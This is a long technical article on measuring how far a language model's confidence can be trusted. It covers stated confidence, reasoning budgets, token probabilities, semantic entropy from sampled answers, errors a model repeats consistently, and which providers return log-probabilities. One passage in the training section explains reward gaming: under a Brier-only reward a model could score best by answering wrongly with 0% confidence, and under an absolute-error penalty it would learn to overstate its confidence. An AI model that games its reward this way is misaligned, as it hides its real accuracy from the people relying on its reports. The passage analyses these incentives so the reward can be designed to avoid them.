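Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question in *ConfidenceBench*, yet its calibration error on the expert exam was 46 points. Its calibration evidently depends on what it is asked, so an operator can't use either benchmark to work out how often a "90%" answer will be right on insurance claims or tax questions. Overall calibration error also doesn't show how reliable a model's highest confidence level is. On the proof task, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 both had an overall error of 12 points, but at the highest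 confidence level GPT-5.2 was off by less than 1 point and Gemini 3.1 by 12.

### Reasoning before the number

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Podolak and Verma tested whether this makes stated confidence more reliable in a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. They wanted to know whether the model has an internal signal of its certainty that it can report directly, or has to explore alternative answers first.

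The researchers collected 270 questions, mostly factual recall or mathematics, and set the length of the model's reasoning. If the model began to finish early, the software added "Wait," to make it continue. Once the reasoning reached the set length, the model had to give an answer and a confidence. For comparison, the researchers computed semantic entropy from ten short answers generated without reasoning.

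With no reasoning, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, barely above chance. A reasoning budget of a few hundred tokens raised the AUROC to 0.80 and accuracy from about 40% to 63%. At the longest budgets, around 3,500 tokens, the AUROC reached 0.85 to 0.88, about the same as semantic entropy (0.88). On factual questions, about 200 tokens were enough to come close to semantic entropy.

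The factual questions give better evidence than the mathematics questions that reasoning improves the confidence itself, because accuracy hardly changed while the ranking of answers by confidence improved. In mathematics, longer reasoning also changed which answers were right, so part of the gain may come from a different mix of errors.

However, stated confidence needed far more computation to match semantic entropy, which used ten short answers totalling about 218 tokens. When reasoning was limited to a similar number of tokens, stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.72 overall, 0.84 on facts and 0.73 in mathematics. The reasoning did produce better answers, with 55% right against 37% for the most common of the ten short answers. An operator who already uses long reasoning gets a better confidence score with no extra computation, but anyone who adds reasoning just for the score could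 get a better one from repeated short answers.

Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no hidden confidence to report and must bring out its uncertainty in the text it writes. To support this, they gave DeepSeek's reasoning to a second model, GPT-4o mini, which estimated how likely DeepSeek was to settle on each answer it had considered. The spread of these estimates predicted errors about as well as DeepSeek's own stated confidence (AUROC 0.841 against 0.851). But the two scores had a rank correlation of only 0.57, so they often ordered the questions differently. The prompt also told DeepSeek to keep reassessing its confidence while reasoning, so the gain could come from that instruction as well as from exploring alternatives. The experiment shows that reasoning helps this model, but it doesn't rule out hidden confidence.

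The model's stated confidence stayed too high even when it separated right answers from wrong ones better. With a few hundred tokens of reasoning, average confidence was about 95% for right answers and about 80% for wrong ones. In *ConfidenceBench*, GPT-5's Brier score (lower is better) improved from 0.141 at the low reasoning setting to 0.117 at the standard one, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at the high one.

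### Training a model to state its real chance of being right

A different reward can make honesty the best policy. Let p be the chance that an answer is right, c the confidence the model states, and y the outcome, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Suppose the reward is the negative of the Brier score for that answer, −(c − y)². The expected reward is then

−p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = −p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

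The first term on the right doesn't depend on c, and the second is zero only when c = p, so stating the true probability gives the highest average score. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 0.70 scores −0.21 on average and stating 0.95 scores −0.27. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

Not every sensible-looking penalty gives a model the most reward for stating its confidence accurately. Suppose the reward is −|c − y|, where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A model that is right 70% of the time would earn −0.42 on average by stating 0.70 and −0.30 by stating 1.00, so it would learn to exaggerate.

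With the Brier reward alone, a model could get the maximum reward of zero by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Adding 1 for a right answer removes this incentive. An honest model then gets p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, where p is its chance of being right, so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its real chance. However, the reward can't give a model knowledge it lacks. A model that can't tell its good answers from its bad ones will do best by stating its overall accuracy every time.

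Damani and colleagues (2025) developed RLCR, which rewards both correct answers and agreement between stated confidence and correctness. Rewarding Doubt also trains stated confidence. Yu and colleagues compared both methods with their own semantic-level reward, which trains the pattern of repeated answers instead. They trained on one set of factual questions and tested on that set and three others.

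| Average ECE / AUROC | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training (repeated answers) | 0.173 / 0.747 | 0.259 / 0.788 | 0.201 / 0.743 |
| RLCR (stated confidence) | 0.163 / 0.702 | 0.199 / 0.703 | 0.184 / 0.675 |
| Rewarding Doubt (stated confidence) | 0.197 / 0.777 | 0.122 / 0.760 | 0.133 / 0.802 |
| Semantic-level reward (repeated answers) | 0.108 / 0.834 | 0.111 / 0.868 | 0.130 / 0.805 |

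RLCR gave better calibration but worse ranking than the untrained models' repeated answers, which is a poor trade for an operator who can recalibrate. The table doesn't show how much RLCR improved the stated number, since the untrained row uses repeated answers instead. Yu and colleagues also ran the rival methods themselves, and their method's lead over Rewarding Doubt shrinks to almost nothing on Mistral.

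Training a model for calibration can make its answers less accurate. Rewarding Doubt cut Mistral's accuracy on web-search questions from 37.5% to 17.6%, and on another unfamiliar set from 41.9% to 19.3%. RLCR's losses on unfamiliar sets were smaller. An operator who adopts a model trained this way should check its answers as well as its confidence.

The semantic-level reward has the model answer each training question eight times. A right answer gets a higher reward when more of the other seven agree with it, and a wrong answer gets a higher reward when fewer do, so the model learns to be consistent when right and scattered when wrong. This doesn't teach the model to be right, because eight wrong answers get the most reward when they all differ. Yu and colleagues therefore keep the ordinary reward for correctness and increase the weight of the semantic-level reward as training proceeds. The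 model doesn't learn to state its confidence as a number, so the operator has to sample several answers to every new question to measure it.

### When the wording and the number disagree

The same model can express different confidence in words and in numbers. When Marashian and colleagues asked two older open models for confidence in each translated word, verbal labels were better calibrated than numbers, with an expected calibration error of 0.12 versus 0.26 for Aya 23 and 0.09 versus 0.24 for Llama 3 70B. But the labels were the best method of finding errors only for Llama, and were the worst for Aya.

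Much of the difference in ECE may come from how labels were converted to numbers. Only about 5% of the translated text was wrong, judging by a random baseline's score, and "very certain" counted as 1. Marking every word "very certain" would have found no errors, yet its ECE would have been about 0.05, better than that of any labels or numbers the models produced.

Those labels answered a direct question. A hedge in a model's prose is harder to compare with a number because the two may refer to different things. For example, a reply can be 95% likely to name the right bridge and still properly hedge about the year it opened. A claim that is likely to be wrong but has no hedge is more dangerous. In Sánchez's session with Fable 5, the false claims had no hedges, so the absence of a hedge was no evidence that a claim was safe. If an operator wants to show both a hedge and a number, software can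 choose the hedge from a recalibrated score for the same claim, so that "probably" always refers to the same range of probabilities.

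## Read the probabilities of the words the model wrote

Reading token probabilities takes no extra prompt and almost no extra computation, because the model has already calculated them. The operator still has to combine them into one score for the answer. The provider also has to return the probabilities, and some leading providers no longer do for their newest models.

### From a list of probabilities to one score

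Let pₜ be the probability the model gave to the token it wrote at position t, pₜ(v) the probability it gave to any token v at that position, and T the number of tokens in the answer. Four scores are common:

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | Σₜ log pₜ |
| Mean log-probability | (1/T) × Σₜ log pₜ |
| Lowest token probability | minₜ pₜ |
| Token entropy at position t | Hₜ = −Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v) |

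Raising e to the sequence log-probability gives the probability of the whole answer. Raising e to the mean token log-probability gives a typical probability per token (the geometric mean), and the inverse of that is perplexity. Most studies average token entropy over the answer.

Suppose a model gives every token a probability of 0.95. An answer of 5 tokens then has a probability of 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77, and an answer of 20 tokens has 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. A threshold of 0.5 would accept the short answer and escalate the long one only because of its length. Averaging over the tokens removes this effect, but a single low-probability token may barely change the average.

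| Answer | Sequence probability | Geometric mean | Lowest token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens at 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 20 tokens at 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 19 tokens at 0.99, one at 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.30 |

The answer in the last row could be a sentence about a treaty in which the model gave a high probability to every word except the year. The lowest token probability shows the uncertainty about the year, while the mean barely changes. But a longer answer is more likely to contain an improbable token, which may be an unusual adjective rather than a doubtful fact.

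Entropy can differ between tokens with the same probability. A token with a probability of 0.5 may have one alternative at 0.5, which gives an entropy of 1 bit, or fifty alternatives at 0.01 each, which gives 3.8 bits.

*Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models* (Kim, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested these scores on four small open models. It rated how well each score picked out bad answers, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. On three datasets where the typical answer had three or four tokens, sequence probability matched or beat mean token entropy in 11 of 12 comparisons. On SQuAD, where the typical answer had 18 tokens, mean token entropy did better on three of the four models, with 0.68 against 0.18 on Llama 2. The two scores differ in more than how they handle length, but the pattern suggests using the probability of the whole sequence for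 answers of a few tokens and a per-token average for longer ones.

### The same fact in different words

A low sequence probability may only mean that the answer can be phrased in many ways. Asked when the Berlin Wall fell, a model might give 0.35 to "1989", 0.30 to "In 1989" and 0.25 to "It fell in 1989". Together these put 0.90 on the right year, but the most likely answer scores only 0.35. The same model might also score 0.35 on an obscure question where it is unsure of the year, giving 0.35 to "1887" and 0.35 to "1889".

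An operator can reduce this wording effect by asking for a fixed format, such as only a four-digit year. If answers need to be free-form, semantic entropy handles the effect by grouping sampled answers by meaning.

Probability also splits when a question has several right answers. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) wrote 12,000 factual questions for *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*. Each had one, two, four or six right answers, such as naming one person who won a given award between two dates. Llama 3.1 70B got 48.0% of the single-answer questions right and 61.7% of those with six answers, but its average confidence, computed from perplexity, fell from 77.6% to 71.0%. A threshold tuned on single-answer questions would therefore send too many of the easier, multiple-answer questions to review.

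### Labels, letters and extracted fields

Token probabilities work best when the answer is short and its wording is fixed. A category label, a multiple-choice letter or a "yes" can fit in one token, so length doesn't affect the answer's probability and there is only one way to write each answer.

Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, a guide for developers, uses the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot", which the model has to label positive, negative or neutral. Suppose the model gives 0.48 to "Neutral", 0.46 to "Negative", 0.02 to "Positive" and the remaining 0.04 to tokens that aren't labels. The operator can divide each label's probability by their total:

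P(label) / Σ P(all permitted labels)

This gives 0.50, 0.48 and 0.02. The near tie between "Neutral" and "Negative" is a good reason to ask a person, and you couldn't see it from the word "Neutral" alone.

Single letters or short codes work better as labels than phrases like "Refund approved" and "Refund denied", which begin with the same word and so can't be distinguished by their first token. "Yes", "yes" and "yes" with a space in front are usually different tokens, so the operator should add their probabilities. When a model extracts an invoice number into a form, only the tokens of the number should count, because the brackets and field names around it have probabilities close to 1 and would raise the average.

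Even with a clean label, the scores can bunch together. Zhang and colleagues computed option probabilities this way on their eight fixed-option tasks and found that instruction-tuned models often put nearly all the probability on one option. A threshold may then have to separate 0.99 from 0.9999, and a displayed "99%" means little until the operator has compared it with checked cases.

### Asking the model whether its answer is true

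A free-text answer can be turned into a one-token question. The operator shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads the probability of "True":

P(True) / (P(True) + P(False))

Researchers call this score P(True). It requires a second, very short request. The check always ends in one word, so the length and wording of the original answer no longer directly affect the calculation, though they can still influence which word the model chooses.

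In Kim and colleagues' tests on small models, P(True) beat sequence probability in only three of 16 comparisons. On TriviaQA, which the models had to answer from memory, P(True) scored between −0.11 and 0.39, while sequence probability scored between 0.70 and 0.78. A negative score means that using P(True) to choose which answers to discard was worse than discarding them at random. P(True) may work better on larger models.

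Large models can still be overconfident, though. When Wang and colleagues used the check on Llama 3.1 70B, the average P(True) was 79.2% on single-answer questions, 31 points above the model's accuracy. P(True) changed less than perplexity did as the number of right answers grew, falling only to 75.4% on questions with six. When the prompt also included other candidate answers, the average stayed near 88%, even further above the accuracy.

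### Confidence at the first word of the answer

In a short factual answer, the first word often determines the rest. A model asked who wrote a play commits to an answer when it writes the first piece of the name. *The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang), a paper at a 2026 workshop on trustworthy AI, tests whether the uncertainty at that point is enough to predict errors.

They had each model write one answer, always choosing the most likely token. They skipped spaces, punctuation and openings such as "Answer:" to find the first token with content. They then took the 100 most likely tokens at that position, rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1, and computed the entropy H:

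first-token confidence = 1 − H / log 100

The score is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. For comparison, Gabriel and Wang sampled ten more answers to each question and measured what share of them meant the same as the original answer. They used a separate language model to compare meanings. The test covered 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from PopQA, another set of factual questions, and another model judged whether the answers were correct.

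| Average AUROC | First-token confidence | Sample agreement (by meaning) | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 0.875 | 0.839 | 0.705 |
| TriviaQA | 0.764 | 0.748 | 0.695 |
| Both | 0.820 | 0.793 | 0.700 |

The averages cover Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. First-token confidence needed one generated answer, while sample agreement needed eleven, plus the work of comparing their meanings. First-token confidence had a statistically significant lead in only three of the six pairings of model and dataset, so it is fair to conclude that the two performed about equally well. Combining them raised AUROC by 0.021 on average.

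Part of the lead may come from finer scores, since ten samples can only give eleven levels of agreement.

The result probably holds for other short questions that a model answers from memory. Kim and colleagues found something similar on TriviaQA with a different signal that also takes little compute. The sequence probability of one answer matched semantic entropy from ten samples to two decimal places on all four of their models. This also suggests that the first token may have no special advantage over the whole answer, but we can't tell from Gabriel and Wang's study because they didn't test sequence probability.

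Sequence probability tends to be less reliable when the model answers from a supplied document. In Kim and colleagues' tests, it scored lower on these questions than on TriviaQA in 11 of 12 comparisons. They argue that a model can give a token high probability while depending on one fragile route from the text to the answer. To find such cases, they repeatedly switched off random parts of the model's attention mechanism, which carries information between tokens, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Adding this measure roughly halved the error rate among the answers a confidence filter had kept, but the method requires direct access to the model.

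The first token's probability can also mislead on short answers. A model may give "John" a high probability even when "John Adams" and "John Quincy Adams" are about equally likely. This score, like any other token probability, also can't expose an error when the model is confidently wrong. Gabriel and Wang recommend that operators tune the threshold to their own field and add other checks where errors are serious. They tested only small models on English questions, without long answers or retrieved documents.

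### Long prose and hidden reasoning

Each token's probability depends on the text before it, including any mistakes. If a model gives two inventors similar probabilities and happens to write "Alexander Graham", the next word, "Bell", will have a probability close to 1 whether or not Bell is the right man. The words in a paragraph about his life may then have high probabilities too. The uncertainty appears only at "Alexander", and it will barely affect an average over several hundred tokens, most of which reflect grammar, punctuation or the earlier choice of Bell.

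Reasoning before the answer creates a more serious version of this problem. For a question q, an answer a and a chain of reasoning r, the probability of the answer is

P(a | q) = Σᵣ P(r | q) × P(a | q, r)

The token probabilities of the final answer only give P(a | q, r), the probability of the answer a given the question q and the one reasoning chain r that the model wrote. Suppose six out of ten chains conclude 42 and four conclude 48. Once a chain reaches its conclusion, the model copies it into the answer with a probability near 1. Both 42 and 48 then look certain, although the model reaches 42 only 60% of the time.

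The same applies to a true-or-false check if the model reasons before giving its verdict. This follows from how the probabilities are defined, but the definition doesn't show how much useful variation remains in a particular model. An operator who can read the final tokens' probabilities should compare them with checked answers before relying on them.

### Which commercial interfaces return token probabilities

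Access often decides whether an operator can use this signal at all. In late 2026, the position at three large providers was as follows:

| Model or interface | Token probabilities |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Unavailable, because reasoning can't be turned off |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning turned off |
| Google: Gemini 3 series | Withdrawn, according to a reply on Google's developer forum |
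| Google: Gemini 2.5 Flash | Worked for one developer in August 2026 |
| Anthropic: Claude through the OpenAI-compatible interface | Request ignored |

According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, developers can request token probabilities only if they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, doesn't offer that setting. Turning reasoning off on the other models may reduce accuracy only slightly when they sort messages into categories, but it can reduce accuracy a lot on harder questions.

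Some older OpenAI models returned errors when developers asked for the probabilities of alternative tokens. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer got the probability of each written token from GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 with reasoning off. Requests for two or more alternatives at each position caused server errors on 5.2 and 5.4. Another developer later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but an error from GPT-5.4 mini. Without the alternatives, an operator can still compute sequence probability and the lowest token probability, but not entropy or the gap between two labels' probabilities.

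Google's guide, written before token probabilities were withdrawn for Gemini 3, gives a limit of 20 alternatives per token, which is enough for most sets of labels, though Gabriel and Wang's formula uses 100. In the forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt reported getting no probabilities from the newer models, and a reply described this as intended. That reply is weaker evidence than official documentation, but it fits the error messages that other developers posted in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*. One of those developers said Gemini 2.5 had stopped returning probabilities too, so even the older models need a test request.

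Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models call Claude. The interface ignores requests for token probabilities without returning an error. Anthropic intends it mainly for testing and recommends its native interface for most production use, so operators should check separately whether the native interface provides these probabilities.

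Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the dependable alternative because an operator who runs one can read the probability of every possible token at every position. Some hosting companies also return token probabilities. EmpirioLabs, for example, lists them among the features of its hosted version of Gemma 4, an open model from Google.

Software that relies on token probabilities should escalate a case when they are missing. If it instead replaces a missing log-probability with 0, it treats the token as certain, because e⁰ = 1, and every answer without probabilities passes the threshold.

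## Sample several answers and measure how far they agree

An operator can ask the model the same question several times and compare the replies even when the provider doesn't return token probabilities, because the comparison requires only text. The replies should agree when the model strongly favors one answer and vary when it is guessing.

### From ten samples to one number

The calculation has four steps:

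1. Draw k answers to the same question, say ten, at a temperature above zero. Temperature is the setting that controls how often the software picks something other than the most likely token. At zero it always picks the most likely one, so the answers would all match and their agreement would mean nothing.
2. Extract the short answer from each reply, such as "1887" from a paragraph about a lighthouse.
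3. Group the answers that mean the same. The usual test is entailment in both directions: given the question, answer A must imply answer B, and B must imply A.
4. Compute the entropy of the group shares, where s_g is the share of answers in group g:

Semantic entropy = −Σ_g s_g ln s_g

Suppose seven of the ten answers give 1887 as the year the lighthouse opened, two give 1889 and one gives 1878. The entropy is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.80 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The maximum for ten samples is ln 10, or 2.30, which occurs when all ten answers differ. Dividing by this maximum gives a score of 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1.

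That score of 0.35 does not mean a 35% chance that the answer is wrong. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *SeSE* about a related score, which only ranks cases from less to more uncertain. An operator who needs a probability has to recalibrate the score on cases with checked answers.

To group answers, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, asked GPT-3.5 whether one answer entailed the other, because its judgements agreed well with people's. They compared each new answer only with the first member of each existing group, so ten matching answers take nine comparisons and ten that all differ take 45. A simple text match is enough for numbers and multiple-choice letters, but the operator has to decide what to do with unusable replies. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency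 Never Notices*, found 20 distinct "answers" from one model on a four-option test, and four after removing replies that named no available option.

### Agreement, entropy and probability weights

Plain sample agreement is the share of the largest group, while semantic entropy also depends on how the other answers are spread. The two can put cases in a different order:

| How ten answers split | Agreement | Semantic entropy (nats) | Divided by ln 10 |
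|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5, 5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.7 | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| All different | 0.1 | 2.30 | 1 |

The even split has lower entropy than the 7, 2, 1 split, so it looks more certain, even though only half the samples support each of its answers. Agreement is therefore the more natural score for deciding whether to act on the most common answer. Entropy describes the full set of answers to a question, including how many different ones the model produces.

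The table uses the frequency-based version of semantic entropy, which counts every sample equally. The original version weights each answer by its probability. Farquhar and colleagues calculate this as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, then add up the results within each group and rescale the totals to sum to 1.

Suppose the ten lighthouse answers all have different wording, and these per-token probabilities are 0.9 for each of the seven answers in the first group, 0.5 for each of the two in the second and 0.3 for the last one. The group totals are 6.3, 1.0 and 0.3, so the shares become 0.83, 0.13 and 0.04, and the entropy falls from 0.80 to 0.55. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, the two versions performed about equally well, so an operator without token probabilities loses little.

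### Evidence from free-text questions

Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023. The best-known test is a 2024 *Nature* paper by Farquhar and colleagues. It used 400 test questions from each of five datasets, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and arithmetic word problems. Six open models answered in one sentence, without source passages. For each question, the researchers checked one answer drawn at temperature 0.1 and computed semantic entropy from ten more drawn at temperature 1.

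| Signal | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with sampled alternatives and solved examples in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Entropy of the answers without grouping by meaning | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activations | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across the model families and sizes. The trained classifier got worse when its training questions came from a different dataset, a problem semantic entropy avoids because it needs no training.

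The advantage of semantic entropy over ungrouped entropy depends on the length of the answers. Names and years vary less in wording than full sentences, so grouping them by meaning helps less. This probably explains why Kim and colleagues found sequence probability as good as semantic entropy on short TriviaQA answers.

### When a model repeats the same mistake

Semantic entropy is zero when a model gives the same answer every time, whether that answer is right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations, such as when a model sometimes names the correct target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a nearly identical wrong one. A model may give the same wrong answer every time if it learned a misconception from its training data.

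Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested the two kinds of error separately on four open models. They drew 15 samples per question and called an error self-consistent if every sample had the same meaning as the model's main answer. Semantic entropy separated right answers from the other errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, which supports the earlier result. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54.

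That failure follows almost from the definition, since these errors have an entropy near zero and a right answer can't have one below zero. Other signals also detected these errors poorly, with an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.63 for token probability and 0.53 to 0.75 for P(True). Tan and colleagues also compared nine model sizes and found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. Sampling may therefore miss a larger share of the mistakes that remain in a better model.

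Estimates of how common confident errors are depend on the questions and the definition used. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) examined facts that a model reliably got right under one prompt but wrong under another. For example, Llama 3.1 8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, then switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful answers. Between 9% and 43% of such errors counted as certain, meaning the model's certainty exceeded the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports a similar range of 10% to 40%. The *HACK* range is not an estimate of how many errors semantic entropy would miss in an ordinary service, because it covers two other measures of certainty as well and excludes errors about facts the model never knew.

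On hard questions, answers that a model gives consistently can still often be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. One of the two tests was GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options. GPT-4.1 reached an agreement of at least 0.8 in 77% of cases, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate overall, but it reached that level in only 62% of cases and was wrong in 36% of them.

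The participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions, and some of the answer keys may be wrong. But when Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with fixed versions, GPT-4.1 again had higher agreement than the mini model (0.89 against 0.82) and the same accuracy. In a small test of newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 had an error rate of 36% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 20% at the same level of agreement. That test used only ten samples per question and had no control over the temperature.

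Some of this agreement comes from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and it chose the same content under every order in only 35% of cases. An operator can expose this bias by shuffling the options between samples and counting votes by content instead of by letter.

### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Reasoning models are usually more accurate, but their remaining errors may be harder to catch by sampling. Althoubi tested this with two sizes of Qwen3, an open model that can answer with its reasoning turned on or off. Both modes use the same underlying model, so differences in training can't explain the result. Althoubi drew eight answers to each question and measured the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same question match. If six answers are wrong, with four identical and two unique, the chance is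 (4 × 3) / (6 × 5) = 0.4.

Turning reasoning on raised this chance in all ten comparisons, which covered both models on five tests. On one mathematics test, it rose from 0.297 to 0.487 for the larger model. The models got different questions wrong in the two modes, so Althoubi repeated the comparison on questions where both modes produced at least two errors. The chance still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough of these questions.

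Reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half of the sampled answers were right, from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. An operator who turns reasoning on should therefore see fewer errors, but a high agreement threshold may catch a smaller proportion of them.

Weighting the votes by another confidence signal didn't solve the problem. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods on eight models and five tests, and none of the 280 combinations clearly beat a plain majority vote. Weighted and plain votes picked the same answer 98.5% of the time. Weights can't change the result when every sample agrees. Zhang and colleagues reported a gain from weighted votes, but their trial was small and used only one model, which is too little evidence for an operator to rely on.

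Samples can also share a mistake from an earlier step. Lin and colleagues point out that an agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, builds each step on its own earlier output. If the agent picked the wrong customer account at step three, ten samples of step nine may all agree on what to do with that account. To find the mistake, the operator would have to sample step three again.

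### Right answers that look like disagreement

Sampling can also flag correct answers as uncertain. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model gives 18 right answers out of 20 to each of two questions. When the question is what the active ingredient in Tylenol is, all 18 right answers are acetaminophen, so agreement is 0.9. When the question is what drug to take for a headache, six are acetaminophen and twelve are ibuprofen, so agreement on acetaminophen is only 0.3, although it is a correct answer.

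The same effect appeared in their tests of Llama 3.1 70B. The model was more accurate on questions with more right answers, but its average agreement fell from 51.3% on questions with one right answer to 35.9% on those with six. This drop was nearly three times as large as the 8B version's, perhaps because the larger model can produce more of the valid answers and alternates between them.

Wang and colleagues propose adding up the sequence probabilities of the sampled answers instead of scoring only the most common one. They report better calibration on mixtures of questions with one and several right answers, without a loss on single-answer questions. But if a model splits its probability between 1887 and 1889, the sum can be high even though at most one year is right. Where possible, it is safer to rewrite the question so that it has one answer, for example by asking for the most recent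 winner of a prize instead of any winner.

Extra detail causes a different kind of false alarm. Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the test put them in separate groups. With one sample giving the year and two giving the date, the entropy is 0.64 nats, even though the answers don't conflict.

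Requiring entailment in only one direction would instead group contradictory answers together. "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998" both imply "1998", so both dates would be added to a group that started with the year. A fixed answer format avoids this problem too. For free text, Zhao and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of how similar each pair of answers is, so that partly compatible answers count as closer than contradictory ones.

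### Long answers

Two biographies of the same person will rarely have the same meaning, even if both are accurate, because one may mention a marriage and the other a degree. Regenerating each sentence doesn't help much, because the new sentence may be about something else.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore split each biography into claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer. For example, "She was born in Leeds" leads to "Where was she born?" The original model then answered each question three more times, without the rest of the biography to copy from. They measured the claim's uncertainty by calculating the semantic entropy of the answers to each question, counting the original claim as one of the answers, and averaging over the questions.

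In a test on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, this method detected false claims better than P(True) or asking the model whether the claim was true. The test was small, and the method requires a lot of computation. A reply with 20 claims and two questions per claim needs 120 extra answers, plus the work of writing the questions and grouping the answers.

Zhao and colleagues instead sample the whole reply several times and check which of the new replies support each claim. This needs far fewer generations. But a new reply may leave out a true claim because it covers other topics, and the omission then counts against the claim. Asking about each claim separately avoids this problem.

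### Cheaper substitutes

Ten samples cost about ten times as much to generate as one, which can cancel out the savings in a system meant to avoid calls to an expensive model. The simplest way to reduce this cost is to stop sampling early when the answers agree. Ding simulated such a rule on the stored answers. It needed an average of 19.8 samples instead of 50, and the majority answer had the same error rate. This doesn't show that agreement remains as good a confidence score when sampling stops early.

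With very few samples, the score is coarse and often overstates certainty. Three answers can only all match, split two to one, or all differ. Suppose a model gives one answer 70% of the time, a second 20% and a third 10%. Three samples will all agree in about 35% of trials, while ten will all agree in about 3%. An operator who acts only on unanimous answers would therefore act far more often with three samples than with ten.

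Another substitute is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes semantic entropy probes, which estimate how much a model's answers would vary if it were sampled repeatedly. Training a probe requires many sampled answers, but nobody has to check whether they are correct. Once trained, the probe needs only one answer to each new question. The operator needs access to the activations, which normally means running an open-weight model. Because the probe learns to predict semantic entropy, even a perfect one would also miss mistakes that the model repeats across samples.

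If checked answers are available, it makes more sense to train the classifier to predict errors directly. Shi and colleagues did this with 512 training questions in each of three settings, and their classifier had a higher AUROC than both semantic entropy and the probe in all three. In Tan and colleagues' tests, a classifier trained this way detected even self-consistent errors, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86, which fell to between 0.69 and 0.79 when the training questions came from a different dataset.

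Asking a different model can reveal mistakes that one model repeats. When Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Simhi and colleagues also found little overlap between models' errors on known facts. But on GPQA, Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 questions that both got wrong (71%), compared with about 38% expected by chance.

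These results differ partly because they count different questions. The 9.6% counts all of Qwen's repeated errors, including those on questions that Llama got right, while Ding counts only questions that both models got wrong. A four-option test also has only three wrong answers, so two models that are both wrong are more likely to pick the same one. Agreement between models is therefore better evidence on open factual questions than on hard multiple-choice ones. Its value also depends on the second model's ability, because a weak model will often disagree with right answers.

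The second model can also check the first model's answer without answering the question itself. Tan and colleagues had it read the answer and trained a classifier on its activations. In detecting Qwen2.5 7B's self-consistent errors on science questions, a classifier using Qwen's own activations had an AUROC of 0.825, one using only Llama 3.1 70B's activations had 0.874, and one using both had 0.879. Qwen's activations added little to Llama's, so an operator could probably use an open-weight model to check a closed model's answers, provided there are enough answers already marked right or wrong to train the classifier.

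## Give a set of possible answers with a guaranteed hit rate

Split conformal prediction builds sets of possible answers that contain the right one at an average rate the operator chooses. It works with almost any signal that can score candidate answers. It doesn't make the model more accurate, and a poor signal leads to large sets.

### Building the sets from checked cases

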